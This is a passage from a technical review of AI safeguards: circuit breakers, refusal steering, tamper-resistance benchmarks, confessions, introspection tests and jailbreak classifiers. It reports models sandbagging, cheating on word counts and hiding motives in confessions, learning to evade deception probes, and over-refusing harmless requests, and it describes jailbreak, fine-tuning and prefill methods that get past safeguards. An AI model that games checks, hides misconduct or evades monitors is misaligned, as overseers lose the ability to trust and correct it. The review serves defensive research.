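Their technique, representation rerouting, fine-tunes a copy of the model and keeps the original unchanged for comparison. It uses two sets of text:

- The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safeguards.
- The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, it also includes examples of refusals.

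A model that refuses reliably rarely enters the states that the training has to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some harmful examples and kept only the reply, so that the model processes harmful text without a request that would trigger a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with) from 5.8% to 2.5%.

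At each training step, both models read the same texts, and the training program compares their activations at two layers. For harmful text, it calculates the rerouting loss:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the list of activations in the original model and h′ is the list in the copy. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training changes the copy's weights to reduce the loss.

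Suppose a harmful sentence produces the activations (3, 4) in the original model. The table shows the loss for four possible results in the copy.

| Activations in the copy | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), before training | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0), partway through | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3), after training | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), opposite direction | −1 | 0 |

Once the activations are at right angles to the original ones, the loss is zero and training stops pushing them. The loss doesn't depend on their size, so (40, −30) also gives zero, but Zou and colleagues found that rerouted activations often became much larger.

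In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to the original activation. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions per token at each layer, so there are an enormous number of such directions, and the loss is the same for all of them. The later layers then receive activations unlike those they learned to use, which probably explains why the output often becomes incoherent.

For harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two lists:

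L_r = ‖h − h′‖

If a harmless sentence produces activations of (1, 2) in the original model and (1.3, 1.6) in the copy, the loss is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Only an exact match gives zero, so the loss penalizes any change in the direction or size of the activations.

The program minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change during training. At step t of T:

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

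For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 training steps. The weight of the rerouting loss falls from 9.97 at the first step to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight of the retain loss rises from 0.03 to 2.5 and then 5. Training therefore emphasizes disrupting harmful states at first and gradually shifts to weighting the preservation of harmless states equally.

The training took 20 minutes on one processor. It changed only an adapter, a much smaller set of weights added to the original ones. The finished model needs no second model to check its output.

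### An exception without an alarm

Circuit breakers lack most of the parts of an ordinary exception mechanism. They respond to an internal state that leads to harmful text, but no separate detector scores that state, and nobody sets a threshold. The trained weights disrupt the state as part of the model's normal computation, and no log records the disruption.

An interrupted model often produces broken text. In one test, Zou and colleagues started a model's reply for it with the first few words of instructions for making an illegal drug. The model's activations changed sharply while it was still reading those words. When the researchers put hyphens in the drug's name, Mistral 7B began to write before the interruption took effect. They report that a model under attack commonly starts on harmful content, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

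In computer arithmetic, "not a number" spreads through later calculations in much the same way, but the IEEE standard also raises a flag. Software that calls a model with circuit breakers receives a finished reply and no error. An operator can't count the interruptions, review the mistaken ones or make the mechanism less sensitive without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they measured refusals, and had to search for refusal phrases and use perplexity to identify broken text.

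They suggest restoring an explicit alarm by adding a probe that detects the disrupted state, stops the reply and shows the user the reason. They also suggest rerouting harmful states towards a refusal or the token that ends a reply, but leave this for later work.

### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested direct requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the training had used. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's reply, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. On Mistral 7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

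Llama's benchmark scores hardly changed. Its conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. By comparison, a version of Mistral trained against one specific attack still had an average attack success rate of 31.7%, and its conversation score was 6.00, while the standard model scored 7.60.

The method also worked on models that use software tools. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone about a fake lottery prize. When they forced Llama-3-8B to begin its reply with the name of a tool, it complied with 82% of the requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

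The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 real requests to a chatbot, Llama's refusal rate nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2% (11 requests to 31), while its benchmark scores barely changed. Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Both stayed well below the 20.6% that Zou and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus.

Across five of the test conditions, rerouting lowered Llama's attack success to 3.1%, while the best probe trained on the same data lowered it to 6.8% at about the same false-alarm rate.

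The method is meant for content that a model should never produce. It doesn't suit an explanation that helps a toxicology student and a poisoner equally, because rerouting would withhold it from both. The 2024 experiments covered only single exchanges.

### Blocked or erased?

Stronger attacks later got past circuit breakers, as Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They tested whether rerouting erases a capability or only blocks access to it, using models trained to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. These models stand in for ones that hide what they can do during a safety test.

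Le and colleagues first unlocked ordinary password-locked models without the password. They found the direction v that separated a model's locked activations from its unlocked ones, then replaced the component along v with its usual unlocked value t:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

If h is (3, 4), v is (0, 1) and t is 10, the result is (3, 10). On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy lost without the password.

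They then added circuit breakers to the lock, so that the model rerouted its activations whenever the password was missing. The same edit now made accuracy slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the loss. Le and colleagues attribute this to the model rerouting its activations again at every token, so that a fixed correction at one layer is disrupted further on.

The model still had the capability, which the researchers describe as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of its normal maximum. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary locked model, which the researchers already knew how to unlock. A low score after rerouting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

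The choice of test can also make a circuit breaker look weaker than it is. Le and colleagues tried the edit on a similar model released by another research group. It appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they scored only the model's choice of answer. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered only 35% once they required coherent answers. Rerouting mainly damages longer passages, so a test that scores a single token can miss its effect.

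### Steering towards refusal

Some designs from 2026 pair an explicit detector with steering, which adds a list of numbers to the model's activations as it generates text. One such list, the refusal direction, is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, the same calculation that Goodfire used for its probes.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) describe a gate of this kind. A linear probe reads the prompt once and estimates the probability p that it is harmful. If p is above a threshold, the software changes the activations y at selected layers for the whole reply:

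y′ = y + αu

Here u is the refusal direction and α is the strength. If y is (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, the new activations are (4, 6). If p is below the threshold, y stays at (1, 2). The probe scores the prompt only once because the words of a reply to a flagged prompt also tend to get harmful scores. A check at every token would keep triggering and push all replies towards refusal.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested the gate mainly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model whose design differs from the usual transformer. The table shows attack success rates for three kinds of jailbreak and the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model refused. CAST (Conditional Activation Steering) is an earlier method that also steers only when a detector fires.

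| Method | Injected opening words | Role-play | Fiction | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12% |
| CAST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12% |
| Steering always on | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86% |
| Steering behind a gate | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12% |

Steering provides the protection in this comparison, and the detector keeps it from affecting harmless requests. With steering always on, the model refused 86% of those requests. When the detector controlled steering, the model refused no more of them than it did without any defence. This is an easy test, though, because the detector's training data included harmless requests of the same kind.

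CAST's scores of 100% are misleading because the automatic judge counted repetitive text as compliance. CAST's steering turned most replies to harmful prompts into such text, and only about one in ten was coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan trace the problem to how CAST measures the refusal direction. A layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the network. CAST takes its measurements from that total, while the gate measures the layer's output before it is added. Once the researchers had a good direction, it made little difference where they applied it.

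The gate also worked on other models, though unevenly. The success rate of attacks using injected opening words fell from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B, from 25% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6.

However, the gate did no better than a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. On a harder set of harmless requests, the model refused 46.3% with the gate and 47.5% with the simple rule. The steering added no protection, so a developer who only wants a refusal could leave it out.

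Bosco and Srinivasan consider the refusal direction valuable mainly because it transfers well between models. After a rotation, a direction from Llama also works in Falcon-Mamba. When there were few labelled examples for the new model, the transferred direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, while a direction calculated from those examples alone detected 62.8%.

### Other responses and finer gates

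Steering is more useful when the desired response isn't a fixed refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards a constructive alternative. Its gate calculates the cosine between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction at every layer, and opens if the average is above zero. This threshold needs no calibration, but the gate relies on the model already leaning towards refusal, so a jailbreak that removes that leaning could keep it closed.

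*REINS* (2026) addresses the broken text that can result when a harmful reply is suppressed without a coherent refusal to replace it. For a harmful prompt, it switches off the internal features that support the harmful continuation, and strengthens features associated with refusal for a fixed number of tokens at the start of the reply. Circuit breakers do something like the first step but don't strengthen refusal features.

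Other designs are meant to change the model as little as possible. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to identify prompts about shutting the model down. The method then tests up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

*GAPS* (2026) also chooses which neurons to steer. It first excludes neurons that carry no reliable information about the unwanted behaviour. Among the rest, it steers only those whose current activation is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the desired one. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 during the unwanted behaviour and 0 during the desired one, with the same spread. *GAPS* would steer the neuron at an activation of 1.5 but not at 0.4.

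A detector is unnecessary if the change is narrow enough to leave on permanently. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the internal paths that carry harmful content. It finds the layer where such content first stands out, zeroes the neurons that respond to it, and measures which later neurons change. It then weakens the most affected neurons in every reply.

TraceRouter blocked an average of 99.6% of attacks across five existing attack types on Llama-3-8B, compared with 97.4% for circuit breakers and 63.2% for the original model. On Mistral 7B, TraceRouter blocked 98.8% and circuit breakers blocked 90.6%. Like circuit breakers, TraceRouter gives the operator no alarm to count or review.

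### Models that anyone can download

Built-in safeguards matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can release a separate filter with such a model, but users can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools "trivial" for users to disable. The gate that Bosco and Srinivasan designed has the same weakness if it runs as separate code. They assume that an attacker can't change the detector or the model's weights.

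A circuit breaker is part of the weights, so it comes with the download and works without the user doing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A circuit breaker can protect against misuse by those users, but highly motivated attackers can alter the weights.

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to remove a trained-in interruption. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this more expensive. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps, but other researchers have found in tests that they fail after several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

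*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. It applied nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. For each combination, it selected the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. The limit is needed because a damaged model may agree to every request but give useless answers.

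Hossain and colleagues scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. After the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74. The undefended Llama-3-8B scored 0.88, and a version with an extended form of circuit breaking scored 0.87. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

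Le and colleagues' fine-tuning mostly failed to unlock a model with circuit breakers, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two studies measured different things. Le and colleagues tried to recover correct answers to science questions, while Hossain and colleagues tried to obtain compliance with harmful requests and searched many settings for the most damaging one. One failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

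Built-in defences did better against weaker tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. After such fine-tuning, the average score was 0.26 with the extended form of circuit breaking and 0.35 without it.

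Developers can go further by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less knowledge to block. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning dangerous biological capabilities through fine-tuning as post-training methods did.

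Users can also get around filtering by pasting the missing information into the prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Circuit breakers can interrupt such an answer wherever the information came from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) released models that combine the two defences, and reports that adding circuit breakers improved resistance to this kind of attack. However, someone can still undo the circuit breakers by fine-tuning the model and then supply the textbook, a combination of attacks that Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

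## Can a model report its own failures?

Circuit breakers interrupt a reply without leaving the operator a record. A language model can also raise an exception openly by calling a function or writing a report that other software can act on. Anthropic has given some models a way to end a conversation, and OpenAI has trained one to write a truthful report after its answer. Researchers have also tested whether models' answers about their internal state reflect what is happening inside the network.

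### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models a tool (a function the model can call by writing a command) that closes a chat and blocks further messages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the tool is for extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive behaviour by users. The company developed it mainly because it is uncertain whether its models have welfare that matters morally, but it also saw some relevance to safeguards.

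*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) lists the main conditions in Claude's written instructions for using the tool that ends a conversation. Claude must first try many times to redirect the conversation and then give an explicit warning. It must never use the tool when someone may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. Storyboard18 reported that the user can still open a new chat or edit and resend an earlier prompt afterward.

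Ensign and colleagues measured how often other models leave conversations when given the option. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had three open-weight models, with about 2 to 32 billion parameters, respond to every user message. The models could leave by calling a tool, writing a fixed phrase, or answering yes to an inserted question about whether they wanted to leave.

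The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high, because models left up to four times as often when another model had written the earlier replies, and the inserted question overstated exits by about 22%. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.06% to 7% in real use.

Models left in response to abuse and harmful requests, as expected, but they also left when a user asked for role-play, insisted on being the assistant, or correctly pointed out a mistake. An operator who received only the exit signal could not tell these cases apart.

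The exit may still catch some attacks that refusal training misses. On a set of synthetic prompts, jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. Jailbroken models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak. This rate is an estimate for two of the three exit methods. A model that calls the tool often writes nothing else, so the researchers measured exits and refusals separately and combined the rates. Harmless role-play also causes exits, so the models may have been responding to the style of the jailbreaks rather than the harm.

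### A separate report after the answer

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession", described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first answers the user as normal. A system message then asks it to report the instructions and objectives its answer should have met, whether the answer met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

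In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. This could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not met.

The confession is rewarded separately from the answer because a shared reward would discourage honesty. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an answer that cheats scores 1 if the judge misses the cheating and 0 if the judge catches it. If the judge read the confession before scoring the answer, an honest admission would lower the score from 1 to 0, and training would teach the model not to admit cheating.

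OpenAI therefore scores the two outputs separately. The cheating answer keeps its score of 1, and an honest confession earns a reward that affects only how the model writes confessions. The model also gains nothing by cheating just to have something to confess, because the confession's reward never counts towards the answer's score.

A second model judges whether the confession is complete and accurate. It does not need a label showing whether the answer broke a rule, so OpenAI can use the method on tasks that have no answer key.

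### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, disobey instructions or make up facts. These tasks differed from its training tasks. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% figure is a share of all answers, so it understates the proportion of misconduct that the confessions missed. Missing 4.4 cases per 100 answers would mean missing 10% of the misconduct if the model misbehaved in 44 of those answers, but 40% if it misbehaved in only 11. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, adds that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests and to less than half in the other.

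The same summary gives a rate of false confessions for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, so they leave some answers out. Among the answers they cover, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, which is a high detection rate, but it also confessed to a hallucination in 21% of the answers that had none, which is a very high false-alarm rate. More than a fifth of the confessions were false, even though the tests were designed to produce many real hallucinations.

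Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely, when it had misbehaved, to admit that it had failed an objective instead of saying that it was unsure. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model rarely reported misconduct in those cases even before training.

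Results seemed to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Its confessions often disclosed that it had given wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. An operator reading them would miss the motive, which is more worrying than the errors.

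### The suspect writes the report

The obvious objection to confessions is that a model that cheats on a task could also lie in its report. A judge that missed the cheating might well miss the lie too.

Barak and colleagues reply that the judge can be fallible as long as honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, training will favour cheating. Confessing honestly is easier, because the model can point to the line of code that fools the tests. If the judge accepts this admission 90% of the time and would believe a denial only 50% of the time, training favours the admission.

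OpenAI tested this idea by training the answers and the confessions against the same weak judge, using word-count tasks like the letter. The answers increasingly fooled the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Word counts are a favourable case because anyone can check the count once the model admits an error. The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to detect and hard to explain. Suppose the judge believes denials 99.9% of the time, but misunderstands 5% of true accounts of the misconduct and marks them as inaccurate. An honest account then earns 0.95 on average and a denial earns 0.999, so training favours denial. The model could also admit a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. ARC's diamond story describes the same difficulty, because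 a false report that the diamond is safe looks exactly like a true one.

The evidence therefore supports confessions mainly for misconduct that is easy to verify once pointed out. An admission is also more informative than a clean report, because a developer can check the admitted fault directly but would have to go through the whole answer again to check a clean report.

Even a report that isn't meant to mislead will omit failures the model did not detect. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or undetected mistakes rather than attempts to mislead. A model that has learned a false fact would probably repeat it in its confession, as it does across the samples that semantic entropy compares.

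Confessions also come only after the misconduct. That may be soon enough for a chat answer, which software can hold back until the confession arrives. But a model that can take actions could delete a database before confessing, unless the software requires a confession before each action takes effect.

### Visible reasoning

Developers can also look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning. This text may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession covers only a fixed set of questions. In a first comparison by Barak and colleagues, a monitoring model that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which the confessions were not designed to report.

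The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring models, because they increasingly solve hard problems without it and can better control what they reveal in it when asked to.

Some of the causes come from how developers build and train models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better able to control its visible reasoning. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

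Confessions may be less exposed to this trend. In OpenAI's tests, they still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning.

### Asking a model about its internal state

A judge can compare a model's confession about its behaviour with the text of its answer. A report about the model's internal state is harder to check because nobody knows what a correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a way around this problem, using experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. The experimenter puts a known concept into the model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything.

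For example, Lindsey found the activations for "dust" by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recording its activations, and subtracting the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents the concept. During the test, software multiplies the list by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, as in steering.

The experimenter tells the model that they may inject a "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model says yes before mentioning the concept and then names the concept correctly. If the model didn't have to say yes first, an injection of "dust", for example, could make it write about dust, and it could then infer the injected concept from its own text.

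Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

Most trials failed. The model often didn't report weak injections, and strong ones produced confused or garbled text. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean was calm.

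The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only two of the 50 replies in trials with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. This is a serious limitation for an exception mechanism, because in normal use nobody knows when to ask or what to warn the model about.

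Another experiment is closer to a practical alarm. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the earlier activations. Attackers sometimes write the start of a model's reply in the same way, so a similar check might help to detect them. The result also shows that someone who can change the activations can change what the model reports.

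### Replications in open models

Other researchers have repeated the injection test on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 that produce the report. The ranges in the table show how much the results depended on which layer received the injection.

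| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models were much better at noticing an injection than at naming the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, regardless of which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. An operator could treat such a report as an alarm but could not rely on the model's account of the cause.

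Some of the "yes" answers may reflect a tendency to agree when injected rather than detection. Under one injection setting, Qwen reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real detection question more often than to either of these, so some of the effect remained.

The last two rows of the table suggest that training suppresses accurate reports. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma made it report nearly six times as many injections, but also caused some false alarms. Adding a small trained correction raised detection on new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the reports to a circuit whose default answer is "no". Components just after the injected layer respond to the injection and weaken the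 later components that produce the "no".

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers reversed this. A probe on the middle layers might therefore give a better alarm than the model's answer.

Training also seems to create the ability to detect injections. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

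*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the main finding in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The concept injection was active only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so it had stopped before the model answered.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

In these tests, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a concept, so a model could pass by detecting anything unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody edited the activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

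Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models, so the models did not need access to their internal state. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

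They conclude that the evidence does not yet show that models monitor their own internal states. Lindsey claims only that models have some unreliable ability to report on those states, and says the mechanism could be shallow.

An alarm can be useful without introspection in the strong sense. A model that reliably reported any unusual state could detect some tampering, but harmless novelty would also set it off, as it does with anomaly detectors that read activations. Detecting an artificially injected concept like "dust" is also weak evidence that a model would report a fault that arose in training, such as a habit of deceiving users, because that fault would be part of its normal state.

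## Which detectors hold up against deliberate attack?

A detector can do well on a fixed set of test cases and still fail when someone tries to evade it. Anthropic has invited hundreds of people to attack the classifiers that screen requests to its Claude models, and published how often they succeeded. Serious attacks are rare and usually take many hours to find, but no version has stopped all of them. In November 2026, the company disclosed that it had held back new models because it judged its classifiers too weak for them.

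### Four levels of pressure

A test result means little without an account of how hard anyone tried to defeat the detector. The tests in the literature apply four levels of pressure:

- Under ordinary variation, nobody is trying to evade the detector, but the inputs differ from the ones it was built on. Long documents and typing errors are examples.
- With reused attacks, the tester applies existing jailbreaks that people designed against other models or defences.
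- In an adaptive attack, the attacker has this particular detector in mind and can revise the attack after each failure.
- In training against the detector, the model earns a reward when the detector fails to flag its behaviour.

A detector's success at one level of attack is weak evidence that it will hold up at the next. For example, the rolling probe for Gemini caught nearly all known jailbreaks but missed many newly disguised attacks.

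Training against the detector requires control over how the model learns, so an ordinary user can't do it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and a developer might do it by accident.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

A detector is a classifier that learns from examples to separate bad cases from harmless ones. An attacker looks for a bad case that the detector will classify as harmless. People who can fool the original network may therefore be able to fool the detector too.

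Adversarial examples are inputs very close to natural ones that a network misclassifies. Attempts to make networks classify them correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of these detectors and found ways to evade them. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific detector. The detectors relied on properties that seemed to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images, but adversarial examples need not have those properties.

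Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general result. Suppose a classifier and its detector together withstand any change to an image up to a distance ε. However someone alters the image within that distance, the system either labels it correctly or raises the alarm. The system also accepts the original, unaltered image. It is then possible to build a classifier with no alarm at all that withstands changes half as large:

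1. Take an altered image that lies within ε/2 of the original.
2. Search every image within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one. The search must succeed, because the original is among them.
3. Output the classifier's label for the accepted image. This image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector did not raise the alarm, so the label must be correct.

If a detector withstands changes of up to 8 units, for example, it can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4. The classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long, but the proof is useful for checking whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The most likely explanation is that the tests of those detectors were too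 weak.

The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but it needs vastly more computation, so detection could still be computationally easier. The theorem also covers only small changes that can be measured as a distance. A jailbreak can rewrite a request entirely, so the theorem doesn't limit how well a jailbreak detector can do. Still, the theorem undermines the assumption that detecting an attack must be easier than resisting it.

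### When training rewards evasion

If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a deception probe fires, the model can earn more reward by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. Both avoid the same penalty, so the developer can't tell from a falling alarm rate which has happened.

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) tested whether language models can learn this kind of evasion. A model rewarded for escaping one probe also escaped groups of probes, and larger groups did not perform significantly better. The probes in a group were similar to one another (cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.7), so they shared many blind spots. A simple anomaly detector did not reliably flag the model either, even though the researchers had fitted it to the retrained model's own harmless output, perhaps because the harmful activations were not unusual enough.

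A developer might keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. These findings suggest that this detector should work quite differently from the one used in training, since a second probe may fail along with the first. OpenAI addresses a related problem by rewarding confessions separately, so that an honest report never lowers the model's reward.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

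Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the company's main defence against jailbreaks. The "constitution" is a written list of principles defining which content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and which to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. The researchers had Claude use the list to generate many artificial requests and replies, then translated these into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on this data to screen user input and another to screen the model's output. When a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the list and generate new training data.

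Anthropic first tested a prototype that blocked information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

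A revised version was more practical. It let through 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% without classifiers, and required 23.7% more computation. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The company then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

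Attacking the classifiers was easier in the demonstration than it would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated users who kept setting off alarms.

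### Reading the answer with the question

The next version dealt with two weaknesses found in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks spread a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier missed it. Others disguised the reply so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which could not see the question. Without the question, for example, that classifier could not tell whether an instruction to add the second ingredient to the first was for making a cake or a poison.

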